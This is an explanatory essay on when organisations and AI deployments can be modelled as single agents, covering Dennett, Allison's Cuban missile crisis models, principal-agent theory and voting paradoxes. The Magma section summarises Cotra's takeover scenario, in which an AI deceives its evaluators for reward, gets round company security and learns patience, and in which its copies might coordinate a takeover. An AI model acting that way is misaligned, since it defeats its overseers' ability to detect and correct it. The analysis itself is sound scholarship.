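# When to Treat an AI Developer, a Government or an AI Deployment as a Single Agent

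## What it means to treat an organisation as one agent

Writers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often describe a large organisation, or a large number of running programs, as if it were one person making decisions. Typical sentences are "The company will race ahead, because it fears its rivals", "The country wants a lead in AI over its adversaries" and "Once it is strong enough, the AI will take control". Anyone who reasons this way assumes that the company, country or AI, like a person, has one set of goals, shares information among its parts and can carry out its decisions.

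When a company is treated as one agent, the first assumption to doubt is that its members share goals. An AI developer, meaning an organisation that trains the most capable AI models of its day, consists of leaders, staff, a board and owners. Saying that it fears its rivals assumes that these people weigh a lost market against a possible accident in roughly the same way, or that only some of them count. With a country, the doubtful assumption is more often that it can act on its goals. A president may want a lead in AI, but the engineers work for private firms and the legislature controls the budget. With "the AI", the doubtful assumption is that information is shared. An AI model is a trained neural network such as Claude or GPT, and it usually runs as many instances at once, each a separate copy with its own context and task. One instance does not automatically know what another has found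 out. A deployment is all the running copies of one or more AI models at work in a setting, with their tools and instructions. So "the AI will take control" is usually a claim about a deployment, though it is worded as a claim about one instance.

An analyst who represents a group as one decision-maker with one set of goals and beliefs is using a unitary model. A disaggregated model represents the same group as several actors, routines or factions whose interaction produces the outcome; the political scientist Graham Allison made two versions of it famous in his study of the Cuban missile crisis. ("Model" in these terms means an analyst's simplified picture and has nothing to do with neural networks.)

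Treating an organisation as one agent and treating it as several are both simplifications, and the better one is whichever predicts the organisation's behaviour better on the question at hand. If a developer's chip supplier raises its prices by half, almost any set of executives would look for another supplier, so the one-agent model works well enough. But if the same developer's head of safety testing asks for a three-month delay to a release, the outcome depends on whether that person can veto the release or only advise, and on how badly the chief executive needs the revenue before the next funding round. Predicting that decision requires treating the developer as several agents.

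### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave this way of thinking its standard form. He proposed the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and set out the method step by step in *True Believers* (1981). One can predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up, as a cook does who knows what happens to a pot left on the burner. One can also assume that it will work as its designer intended, which is how people predict alarm clocks without opening them. Where neither is practical, one can take the intentional stance. One treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

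The intentional stance gives coarse predictions. Dennett observed that in a typical chess position it narrows a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering, and that it won't predict a stock trader's exact purchases. Predictions about companies should be similarly coarse. It is safer to predict that a developer will respond to a rival's launch than to predict the week in which it will respond.

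Dennett also saw that the intentional stance can fit a thing's behaviour without helping anyone predict it. A lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. But everyone already knew the lectern would stay put, and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. Much of what people say after an event about what a government "really wanted" has the same defect.

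Anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance, but Dennett held that how well it then predicts is an objective fact, so agency is not just up to the observer. He imagined a Martian physicist who can compute every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. The Martian still misses something if it fails to see that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. By the same reasoning, a useful rule of thumb is that the unitary model of an organisation is safe where replacing the people inside with others in the same posts would not change the outcome. Dennett also allowed that one real pattern does not exclude another, so a company can fit both models at once, each for different questions.

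He was also clear about where the stance fails. When a person deceives themselves or holds contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about which belief they "really" hold. Similarly, when a company's policy team supports a law while its trade association lobbies against it, the question of what the company believes may have no answer, even though each office's behaviour is predictable.

Dennett's examples were mostly people, animals and machines, but the philosopher Christian List makes a strong case for treating groups as agents too. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) points out that economists model firms, and many scholars of international relations model states, as rational actors, and that a profit-maximising firm may fit the textbook picture of a self-interested calculator better than any human being does. If the best available explanations of what firms and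 states do require group-level goals and beliefs, he argues, there is provisional reason to think that the groups have them. Even if members disagree bitterly for years, the group still counts as an agent in his view as long as its overall behaviour can't be explained without treating it as one. An objection to the unitary model based on a quarrel inside a company therefore has to show that the quarrel changes the answer to the question at hand.

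For Dennett, being an agent consists in being successfully predictable as one, whereas List treats successful prediction only as evidence that a group has states that represent the world, states that set its goals, and the capacity to act on both. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks whether groups really exist and offers an alternative to List's theory in which individuals synchronise their intentions. Which account is right makes little difference to forecasting.

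### Utility, games and equilibrium

Much of the literature expresses the same ideas in numbers. A rational agent chooses the action that it expects to serve its goals best, given what it believes. The agent assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, which is higher for outcomes it prefers. When an action's outcome is uncertain, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results.

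Suppose launching a product now has a 90% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 10% chance of an accident worth −50, while waiting is worth 5 for certain. The expected value of launching is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so an agent with these values waits. If the head of sales rates the same accident at −20, the expected value becomes 7, and the head of sales would launch. "The company's utility" is therefore undefined here until someone specifies whose valuation to use.

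A utility function that gives every outcome the same value is the mathematical counterpart of Dennett's lectern. It makes every action equally good, so it fits any behaviour and can't predict what the agent will do. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) builds a formal test of group agency on Dennett's approach, and excludes such empty cases by requiring that a genuine agent respond differently in at least two circumstances.

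A game is any situation in which each player's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as their own. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Everybody driving on the left is an equilibrium because nobody gains by switching sides alone, and so is everybody driving on the right. Race models, in which rivals trade safety against speed in developing advanced AI, are games too. The mathematics doesn't determine who counts as a player, so an analyst who labels a row of the payoff table "Company A" has adopted a unitary model of that company before calculating anything.

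### Three meanings of "acting as one"

People also say that a group "acts as one" when they mean something weaker than agency, such as correlated behaviour, coordination or shared goals. Behaviour is correlated when several actors do similar things because they are alike or see the same thing, without any agreement between them, as when pedestrians all put up umbrellas in the rain. Actors coordinate when they adjust to one another, by communicating or by anticipating each other, as when workers walk out on the same morning. Actors share a goal when they want the same outcome. For example, two laboratories may both want a malaria vaccine, even if neither has heard of the other.

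A group can easily have some of these features without the others. The vaccine laboratories may waste a year duplicating each other's experiments. Buyers and sellers in a market, an example that Jørgensen and colleagues use, coordinate very well even though they want the price to move in opposite directions. A jazz ensemble coordinates without a leader.

The difference matters when someone wants to intervene. Suppose five developers release similar products in the same month. Stopping one may slow the others if the five were reacting to one another, but not if they all released because the same new chips had arrived.

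None of this is yet enough to make a group an agent. List holds that when workers strike, the agency stays with the individuals, even if they share intentions. Firms and states also have an organisational structure with a decision procedure, which is a rule for turning members' views into an action, such as a vote, a veto or one person's order.

### The name-replacement check

A reader can find the unitary model in a text by replacing the organisation's name with the people or systems who would have to act for the sentence to come true, then checking whether the conclusion still follows. For example, "The company will release the AI model" becomes "the chief executive will order the release, the safety team will agree or lose the argument, and the engineers will ship it". If the argument still works, the name was harmless shorthand. If it now needs an extra premise, such as that the safety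 team cannot block a release, the original argument relied on that premise without stating it. The premise may well be true, and the check only makes it explicit.

An argument that treats an organisation as one agent sometimes becomes stronger when restated in terms of the people involved. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the AI strategist Karnofsky imagines how rival companies would react if the developer Anthropic dropped out of the race. He says they would be delighted, because their chances of winning would go up and recruiting would get easier. In terms of people, the recruiting point is that researchers who want to work at the frontier would take jobs elsewhere, which holds whatever a rival's board thinks. His remark that these companies "don't believe in the risks" holds up less well,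 since people within a company may disagree about the risks.

### Magma

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Karnofsky's at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives a longer example. In it, an imaginary AI company named Magma trains a single AI model, Alex, on a wide range of tasks, with human judgements supplying much of the reward. Magma then sets hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to work on scientific research. Cotra argued that an AI takeover was more likely than not if companies race forward, this training method scales far enough, and the companies' safety effort is "naive", meaning that it secures good everyday behaviour without special vigilance about a takeover. She offered the assumptions about racing and safety effort as starting points for discussion,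 not as facts. One company with one all-purpose AI model was also not her main expectation.

Cotra's core argument is that human evaluators make predictable mistakes during training, so an AI model that understands its situation can sometimes earn more reward by deceiving them than by being honest, and training strengthens whatever earns reward. For the check, Cotra's text identifies the people within the organisation: leaders who set the standard for release, engineers who design the tasks, researchers who watch for bad behaviour, and evaluators who score it. The argument still holds when all of them are written in. It depends on evaluators having blind spots and on training continuing, not on the leaders and researchers agreeing about anything.

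Treating Magma as a single agent also affects Cotra's conclusion at a later step. Researchers catch Alex doing something egregious, such as getting round Magma's security. Magma penalises the behaviour and carries on, and Alex learns patience. In more detail, this step involves a researcher who reads the logs, a manager who hears about it and an executive with the authority to shut Alex down. Any of them might halt the project, go to the press or give way, and the conclusion depends on who prevails. Cotra explicitly assumes a naive safety effort, which settles the outcome in her scenario, so there is no fallacy in her text. Anyone who repeats her conclusion as a forecast about real developers needs evidence about how the people involved would act.

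Cotra's "Alex" should also be read as a million instances, each with its own task. A takeover would require them to want compatible things, recognise the same moment to act and act together. Their common training is a good reason to expect correlated behaviour, though Cotra also allowed the copies to specialise after deployment, which could make their behaviour diverge. Even if their behaviour were correlated, they would still need to coordinate, which the single name makes easy to miss. The quotation marks in the title of Karnofsky's *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* signal caution about whether software has aims, which is a separate question from how many instances would have to share one.

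Karnofsky adopted Magma for his own work on strategy. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes "Magma's predicament", in which deploying powerful AI may cause a catastrophe, but holding back may let somebody less careful cause one instead. He wrote that he followed one laboratory "purely for convenience", since he would say much the same about others. That is a fair reason to discuss one company rather than five, but it doesn't address whether that company can be treated as a single agent. He advises Magma to gather evidence of danger and use it to argue for slowing AI development everywhere. This advice treats Magma as one agent, although the researchers who would find the evidence are not the investors who would pay for the slowdown.

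Karnofsky's *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (2022) makes the simplification explicit. It assumes that Magma and a fictional international agency are both "good actors" in what they do as well as in what they intend, and so stipulates that they can carry out their decisions. Karnofsky noted that real relations between two such bodies could be less trusting. A commenter went further, asking what the "pressure to race" consists of and doubting that OpenAI or DeepMind knew what they would do with great power if they had it.

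*Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed very soon*, a follow-up to Karnofsky's analysis, gives two forecasters' estimates of the chance that Magma would avoid an existential catastrophe caused by AI. The estimates were 25% and 56%, with ranges that together ran from 10% to 78%. They are for a company without factions. To apply them to a real developer, one would first have to estimate how likely its researchers are to report a warning sign, and whether anyone who can stop the training run would listen.

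## The models to choose from: one actor, routines, bargaining and delegation

Estimating whether a researcher's warning would reach someone able to stop a training run requires a model of how organisations decide. Political scientists have a well-known set of such models, which Graham Allison developed by studying the Cuban Missile Crisis. In October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy spent a week in private discussion with a group of advisers, the ExCom, and announced a naval blockade on 22 October. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles.

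*Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) explained the blockade three times, each time from different assumptions. Allison's book *Essence of Decision* (1971) gave the three models the names now used: rational actor, organisational process and governmental politics. He compared the analyst to someone who watches chess on a screen and can't see who moves the pieces. Most viewers would assume one player who wants to win. After enough games, a viewer might suspect several organisations, each moving its own pieces by a fixed routine, or a committee whose members bargain over every move and will let their side lose a knight if that improves the position of their own rook.

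### One actor with a purpose

The rational actor model is the unitary model applied to states, with the nation's choice as the unit of analysis. The nation has one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of what follows from each. An analyst explains an act by finding the goal it served best. Under the model, a nation also becomes less likely to choose an option when the expected consequences of that option get worse.

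To explain why the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba, Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, whose explanation Allison took as the standard one, tested each objective that Soviet leaders might have had against the details of the deployment. They rejected the idea that Khrushchev was only probing American intentions because his forces were installing intermediate-range missiles as well as medium-range ones. The intermediate-range missiles were more expensive and easier to spot, so they made little sense as a probe. In his book, Allison settled on the explanation that Soviet leaders wanted to repair a nuclear balance that favoured the United States.

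The American choice looks equally sensible. The ExCom considered doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Fidel Castro, an invasion, an air strike and a blockade. The blockade was firmer than a protest and less dangerous than an attack. It left the next move to Khrushchev, who could avoid a clash by turning his ships round. Any clash would take place in the Caribbean, where the American navy was far stronger. The same facts explain the Soviet withdrawal. The United States had the advantage at every step short of nuclear war, and a nuclear war would have destroyed the Soviet Union, so taking the missiles home was the least bad option left.

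The weakness of this method is that an analyst can nearly always find some goal to fit the act, as Dennett's lectern illustrates. Horelick and Rush did better because they used the details to rule out goals.

### Organisations with routines

Presidents personally do very little of what governments do, so the organisational process model's unit of analysis is an organisation's output, such as a patrol, a report or a budget. To explain an output, an analyst identifies the routine that produced it, and usually predicts that the organisation will do tomorrow roughly what it did today. Leaders can choose among the programmes their organisations have already rehearsed and make small changes to them, but they can seldom get a new one within a week.

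Pearl Harbor shows the contrast with the rational actor model most clearly. By 7 December 1941 Admiral Kimmel, the American commander there, had received a war warning, a report that the Japanese consulate was burning its papers, and several other signs of an attack. A competent single actor with that information would have sent the fleet to sea and put up air patrols, but as Allison observed, the Navy did exactly what it had done the day before.

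The routines model explains little about why Khrushchev wanted missiles in Cuba, but it helps explain how they were deployed. Soviet crews laid out their anti-aircraft batteries in the same trapezoid they used at home to guard strategic missiles, and a CIA analyst, Colonel Wright, recognised the pattern in U-2 photographs. A government intent on secrecy would hardly have chosen to leave such a clue, but crews following their usual layout would leave it without thinking about it.

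Routines also determined when Kennedy learned of the missiles. An agent in Cuba saw the rear of one on 12 September, but such reports typically took nine to twelve days to reach Washington. This one arrived two days after the top American intelligence board had concluded that the Soviet Union would not send offensive missiles. Officials had meanwhile steered U-2 flights away from western Cuba for fear of losing a plane. They agreed on 4 October to look there, but the successful flight did not take place until ten days later, partly because the CIA and the Air Force were arguing over whose pilot should fly it.

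Routines also produced the options that reached the president. Several members of the ExCom wanted a "surgical" air strike on the missiles alone. Air Force planners, who already had plans for dealing with Castro, proposed as many as 500 sorties against missile sites, storage depots, airports and, in deference to the Navy, the guns facing its base at Guantánamo. They also classed the missiles as "mobile", which meant that a limited strike might miss some. In the second week of the crisis, when the blockade was already in force, civilian experts worked out that moving a missile and setting it up again took six days.

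To explain the withdrawal, an analyst using this model would ask what the two leaders could no longer control. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 without Moscow's permission, and the same day another strayed into Soviet airspace. Both leaders had reason to end the crisis before subordinates following standing orders escalated it.

Much of the model comes from Richard Cyert and James March's study of business firms, *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). The book treats the firm as a coalition whose members never fully agree on its purpose. They can tolerate this because most goals are minimum levels that nobody may fall below, and because the firm attends to its goals one at a time. One department deals with this month's problem by its own standards, and another deals with next month's by different ones, so the conflict stays unresolved because nobody has to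 weigh all the goals at once.

Allison drew up such a list of minimums for the US Air Force. One was that its share of the military budget must not fall. Kennedy's first budget gave the Air Force about 4% more money, but its leaders protested loudly because their share had gone down. The protest puzzled civilians in the Pentagon.

Attending to goals one at a time is a deeper problem for the unitary model than slowness or red tape. A utility function sets exchange rates between goals, such as how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth. If a company's lawyers handled the last decision and its sales staff handle the next, an outsider may find two different exchange rates even though no one in the company has changed their mind.

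### Officials who bargain

The governmental politics model treats outcomes as the result of bargaining among people in particular jobs. To explain an outcome, an analyst identifies the players, what each wanted and what power each had, and shows how their bargaining produced it. The result may match nobody's intention. It may also be unstable, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when each voter's preferences are consistent. The model's best-known prediction, "where you stand depends on where you sit", is that an official's job determines the official's opinion.

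The members of the ExCom saw different problems in the same photographs. For Kennedy, doing nothing was out of the question, because he had assured the public that there were no offensive weapons in Cuba, Khrushchev had privately promised him that there would be none, and Republicans were attacking him over the island in an election season. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, at first thought that the missiles changed little, since a missile launched from Cuba would do no more damage than one launched from the Soviet Union. The military chiefs saw a chance to get rid of Castro.

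President Kennedy at first wanted the air strike. By Wednesday evening, a day after the president saw the evidence, McNamara, the president's brother Robert and his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen had united behind a blockade. These were the advisers he trusted most, and in Allison's telling he cared more about who supported the air strike than how well they argued for it. If the missiles had been found eighteen months earlier, during the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, neither Robert Kennedy nor Sorensen would have been in the room, and Allison thought an air strike would most probably have followed. If he was right, the decision fails the rule of thumb that a unitary model is safe when other people in the same posts would have done the same.

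Allison had little evidence in 1968 about bargaining in Moscow. He suggested that struggles over resources in the Kremlin may have kept the Soviet Union from building a large force of long-range missiles, which would help to explain why placing shorter-range ones in Cuba looked attractive. Later evidence revealed a bargain over the withdrawal that is missing from his account. On 27 October, Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, and the president kept this from several of his advisers.

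Allison also used the three models to predict when North Vietnam would surrender, which was harder than explaining a finished crisis. Under the rational actor model, it would surrender when fighting did it more harm than good, so bombing would help. But none of the five historical surrenders Allison had examined came at that point. Under the organisational model, he expected military reports to understate the losses and the first peace feelers to clash with what the army was doing. Under the political model, he expected surrender to follow a change of leaders, or of the balance of power among them, since people who have tied their careers to a war rarely conclude that it is lost. North Vietnam did not surrender. The United States withdrew in 1973, under a president who had not started the war. The political model gave a fair description of how a country gives up a war, but Allison had applied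 it to the wrong country. He had assumed that North Vietnam would surrender, and choosing a different model would not have corrected that assumption.

### Delegation and teams

Economists use a narrower model, the principal-agent model, for the relation between a boss and a subordinate. A principal, such as an owner or a board, hands a task to an agent who has other interests and knows things that the principal can't observe. ("Agent" here means someone who acts on another's behalf.) Economists explain the agent's behavior by its incentives and private information, and they predict that the agent will do what the principal can measure and pays for.

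Suppose a board wants its head of testing to test a product carefully. Careful work costs that person effort worth $10,000 to them. The board can't see the effort, only whether a serious fault turns up in the first year. The chance of a clean year is 95% after careful testing and 75% after hasty testing. If the board pays a bonus *B* for a clean year, careful testing is worth the trouble only if

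0.95*B* − 10,000 ≥ 0.75*B*,

so *B* must be at least $50,000. Now suppose the company also pays the head of testing $30,000 for meeting the launch date, which careful testing would miss. Care now costs that person $40,000 in all, and *B* has to rise to $200,000. A board that leaves it at $50,000 will get hasty testing, although every member of the board wants careful testing. An outsider who judged the company by its behaviour would conclude that it puts little value on safety, and would be wrong about the board and right about what to expect.

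Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner took the opposite case in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). The members of a team, in their sense, share a goal completely but know different things, and the problem is who should tell what to whom. Say that two colleagues each run one test on a product, and that each test comes out clean with probability 0.7, independently of the other. A launch is worth 10 if both tests are clean and −20 if either isn't, and not launching is worth 0. If the colleague in charge of the launch looks only at their own test and launches when it is clean, the expected value is

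0.7 × (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20) = 0.7.

If they wait for the other result first, it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 10 = 4.9, so waiting is worth up to 4.2. If the delay loses the team more than that, it does better not to wait, and 21% of the time it will launch a product with a fault that one of its members has already found. Both colleagues are rational and honest and want the same thing, though from outside the launch looks like recklessness or a cover-up. The agent's report that reached Washington two days too late is a similar case.

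### The case for keeping one actor

The classic defence of the unitary model against these objections is Milton Friedman's essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics" (1953), which argues that we should judge a theory by its predictions. An expert billiard player does not work out the geometry and mechanics of his shots, but a theory that assumes he does will predict them well. On this view, showing that a firm's managers quarrel, or that they never calculate the quantities in an economics textbook, is no objection to treating the firm as a single profit-maximiser.

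Friedman also explained why it should work to treat firms as if they calculate how to maximise profit, even though they don't practise as billiard players do. Under competition, firms that behave very differently from profit-maximisers lose money and close, whatever their managers believe they are doing, so the remaining firms look as if they had made the calculation.

This argument is weaker where competition does less to weed out bad decisions. A bakery sets prices every day, quickly finds out if they are wrong, and has many rivals. A state faces a missile crisis perhaps once in a generation, and if it handles the crisis badly, no better-adapted state replaces it. The developers of the most capable AI models are closer to the state, because there are few of them and investors can carry one through years of losses. Competition also favours whatever keeps a company going, which in a fast-growing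 market may be a talent for raising money. Friedman's defence therefore gives good support to unitary predictions about a developer's prices and hiring, but much less to those about a single large decision on safety.

Treating a state as one actor also makes analysis more tractable, and this argument does not depend on competition. *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond 1992) says that scholars of international relations do this mainly to save their effort for the relations between states. Two states with two options each can produce four combinations of choices. If each state consists of five officials with two options each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. An analyst also has to stop dividing somewhere, so every disaggregated model still treats some smaller unit as a single actor. Allison's organisational model, for example, breaks up the government but leaves the Navy whole,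 although the Navy has factions too.

Explaining a decision as the result of bargaining requires evidence of who wanted what. Allison admitted that documents rarely record this and that participants misremember it. Outsiders without such evidence may do better with a crude single-actor model than with a bargaining model whose factions they have had to imagine.

### Which objections survive

Not all of Allison's critics wanted to restore the single actor. Bendor and Hammond admired his book but argued that readers relied on its models more than they should. They sorted models of policy-making by the number of decision-makers and by whether those decision-makers share goals, are fully rational and have complete information. Allison's organisational and political models are hard to tell apart under this scheme, because both can describe several imperfectly rational people with conflicting goals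 and incomplete information. The scheme also covers people who share goals but not information, the case that Marschak and Radner studied. Bendor and Hammond thought this case was the best one for studying coordination.

Bendor and Hammond criticized the rational actor model most, calling it far too simple for a fair comparison with the other models. Allison's rational state mostly pursues one goal, at one moment, without uncertainty, and scarcely considers how its adversary will respond. They used a small game to show what he had left out. The United States can inspect Cuba intensively or casually, and the Soviet Union can install missiles or hold back. The American payoffs are as follows.

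| | Soviet Union installs missiles | Soviet Union holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive inspection | 1 | −1 |
| Casual inspection | −1 | 2 |

If the Americans were sure to inspect closely, the Soviet leaders would hold back; if the Soviet leaders were sure to hold back, the Americans would save themselves the trouble of inspecting; and if the Americans didn't inspect, the missiles would go in. No pair of fixed choices is a Nash equilibrium. The only equilibrium is for both sides to choose at random, with the right probabilities. Let *q* be the probability that the Soviet Union installs missiles. The Americans are indifferent between inspecting closely and casually when

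*q* − (1 − *q*) = −*q* + 2(1 − *q*),

which gives *q* = 0.6.

This objection still holds. In this game, two perfectly unified, perfectly rational states behave unpredictably, so erratic behaviour by a company or a government is not in itself evidence of internal division. The missile crisis also does not show that unitary models explain crises badly, because Allison tested only a weak version.

Bendor and Hammond objected to the organisational process model on the grounds that simple rules can produce complex behaviour. They took a rule that sets next year's value of *x* at 3.7*x*(1 − *x*). Starting from 0.4, it gives 0.888, 0.368, 0.861 and 0.444, and never settles down. They also argued that organisations can be less limited than their members. If several teams work separately on the same component and each has a probability *p* of finishing in time, the chance that at least one of *n*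 teams finishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Four teams with an even chance each give the organisation a chance of about 94%. The US Navy used parallel teams in this way for its Polaris missile. Herbert Simon, one of Allison's main authorities, had praised routines for letting people do together what none of them could work out alone.

So the general claim that bureaucracies are rigid and predictable doesn't follow from the fact that they use routines. Bendor and Hammond said, though, that their point was one of logic and that they had no evidence about how any particular agency behaves. Their argument doesn't undermine Allison's more modest claim that leaders choose from the options their organisations know how to supply. The 500-sortie air strike is still a good example of that.

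The political scientist Stephen Krasner criticized the governmental politics model in 1972. He argued that presidents choose their senior officials, who therefore tend to share their values, and that a president who pays attention to an issue can make the bureaucracy produce alternatives. Bendor and Hammond also questioned the model, asking why someone who can dismiss his subordinates should bargain with them at all. They found little bargaining in the ExCom and concluded that Kennedy had simply chosen the blockade. They added that people who want the same thing may still disagree because they expect different results from the same act. New evidence can settle that kind of dispute, while a dispute about goals usually takes a concession.

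Krasner's objection holds for decisions that one person cares about, understands and has the authority to make. The unitary model works well there, with that person's goals in place of the organisation's. But attention alone isn't enough. On Sunday 21 October, Kennedy personally asked the general who commanded the tactical air forces whether a surgical strike was possible. The general again said he could not guarantee more than 90% success. By Allison's account, that estimate was wrong and was not based on careful study. Kennedy had first wanted an air strike, and he chose the blockade after hearing that the strike he wanted was not available.

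The general was not bargaining. This fits Bendor and Hammond's observation that subordinates who know more than their boss have little reason to bargain, because bargaining would make the boss suspicious. They exert influence through which problems they report, what advice they give and how they carry out the decision. So for an organisation with a strong chief executive, the principal-agent model is often a better replacement for the unitary model than the governmental politics model is.

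The historical record is a separate problem for Allison's account of the Cuban missile crisis. Allison and Philip Zelikow revised *Essence of Decision* in 1999, but the historian Barton Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, judged that the new edition neither explained the crisis nor fixed some of the first edition's conceptual faults. In 1968 Allison wrote that Kennedy refused to trade away the Jupiter missiles because the middle of a crisis was no time for concessions, but Kennedy in fact made the trade and hid it. Allison himself called parts of his reconstruction speculative. It is safest to use the crisis as a source of hypotheses about how organisations behave and to test them on other cases.

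### One early release, five explanations

A hypothetical developer planned to release an AI model in September but releases it in July. One safety test has produced a worrying result, and nobody has acted on it.

Under the rational actor model, a rival was about to launch, and the developer judged two extra months of sales worth the added risk. In an explanation based on routines, staff had written the release checklist for an earlier AI model, before this test existed, and went ahead once they had ticked every item. In a bargaining explanation, the head of sales wanted to launch in July and the head of safety wanted September, and the head of safety gave way in return for a larger team. Under the principal-agent model, a launch manager who would earn a bonus for an early launch told the chief executive that the result was minor. If the developer was a team in Marschak and Radner's sense,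 everyone would have stopped the launch over that result, but the tester who had the result didn't know the date had moved, and the people who moved the date didn't know about the test.

All five explanations end with the same release on the same day, so the release can't show which is right. To tell them apart, we can trace who in the company received the test result, when, and what they did next. If the developer acted as a single agent, the people with the power to delay had the result, broadly agreed on what it meant and weighed it against the rival's launch. If it followed routines, the result reached someone, but no procedure required them to act on it. If the release came out of bargaining, there would be conflicting assessments of the result and concessions unrelated to it. If there was a principal-agent problem, what the chief executive heard would differ from what the launch manager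 read. If the company was a team, the result stopped with someone who had no reason to withhold it.

Outsiders seldom see any of this, and most of what they know about disputes inside AI companies comes from departures, leaks and lawsuits. But they can see the launch date. If the rival announces a delay in June and the developer returns to a September launch, the rational actor explanation becomes much more plausible. If the developer releases in July anyway, the cause more likely lies inside the company, though outsiders can't tell from the date which of the other four explanations is correct.

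## When a group's decision procedure gives it consistent goals

A company can be irrational even if everyone in it is rational. People with consistent views can form a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or one that accepts every reason for a decision and then rejects the decision. Whether this happens depends on the group's decision procedure and on the particular combination of views its members hold.

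### Release, test or hold

Suppose a company has three factions with one vote each. They must choose between releasing an AI model now (R), testing it further (T) and holding it back indefinitely (H). The sales faction ranks the options R, T, H, a cautious faction ranks them T, H, R, and the third faction ranks them H, R, T. Members of the third faction would rather not release the model at all, but they think more tests would take months and reveal nothing, so if it will be released anyway, they want it released now.

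Each ranking makes sense, but when the factions vote on two options at a time, R beats T, T beats H and H beats R, each time by two to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

The company still has to choose one of the three. If the chair calls a vote between R and T and then puts the winner against H, the company holds. If the chair starts with T against H, it releases, and if the chair starts with R against H, it tests further. A chair who knows the three rankings can therefore get any outcome by keeping that option out of the first vote. Anyone who saw only the result would think the company preferred it, when the result depended on the order of the votes.

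Three voters can rank three options in 216 combinations, leaving ties aside, and 12 of those (about 6%) produce a cycle. If all combinations were equally likely, cycles would become more common as voters and options were added. But even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. Colleagues who read the same reports and hired one another are unlikely to have random preferences, so cycles are worth checking for in a committee but aren't the norm.

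In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. He considered every possible procedure for turning the rankings of two or more people, over three or more options, into a ranking for the group, and he set five conditions:

- The procedure works whatever rankings the members have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
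- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
- No member is a dictator, meaning someone whose preferences the group always adopts.

No procedure meets all five conditions. *Salvaging Majority Rule* (Starr and Kravitz, 2009) points out that for any four of them, some procedure meets all four. The theorem doesn't show how often a given procedure will fail in practice, since the combinations of rankings that make it fail may never come up.

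In most familiar voting systems, adding or removing a third option can change how the group ranks the other two. Suppose five directors are choosing between release (R), testing (T) and a third option (H), and each gives three points to their favourite, two to the next and one to the last. Three directors rank the options R, T, H and two rank them T, H, R, so testing wins with 12 points to release's 11. If H, which is nobody's favourite, were off the ballot and each director gave two points to their favourite and one to the other option, release would win by 8 to 7.

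The three directors who want R can make it win by pretending to like T least, which cuts T to 9 points and leaves R in front with 11. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a voting rule accepts any set of rankings, always picks a single winner, has at least three possible winners and has no dictator, then in some situations a voter can gain by misreporting their preferences. So even if outsiders can read the minutes of a meeting, what executives argued for is imperfect evidence of what they want.

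### Accepting the reasons and rejecting the conclusion

Groups need consistent beliefs as well as consistent preferences. Suppose a company's policy is to block a release if and only if the AI model has a dangerous capability and inadequate safeguards against its misuse. Three reviewers apply the policy.

| | Dangerous capability? | Safeguards inadequate? | Block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | yes | yes | yes |
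| Reviewer B | yes | no | no |
| Reviewer C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A majority finds that the capability is present and a majority finds the safeguards inadequate, yet a majority votes against the block that those findings require. No reviewer has made a mistake in reasoning. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this problem in courts with several judges, and the philosopher Philip Pettit generalised it as the discursive dilemma.

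*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a starker case. The workers who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three workers rejects a different one of these premises, so each premise has majority support even though all three workers oppose the sacrifice.

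List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Their theorem covers any procedure that accepts every combination of consistent individual views, gives everyone's opinion equal weight and settles every question by the same rule. No such procedure can guarantee that the group will take a view on every question, avoid contradicting itself and accept whatever follows from what it has already accepted.

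The proof for the three reviewers uses three statements: "the capability is present", "the safeguards are inadequate" and "those two statements are not both true". Each has exactly two supporters. If the panel counts every reviewer equally and treats every question the same way, its view of a statement can depend only on the number of supporters. It must therefore accept all three statements or none. It can't accept all three, because they can't all be true. Since it has to take a view on every statement, accepting none would mean denying each of the first two while holding that both are true.

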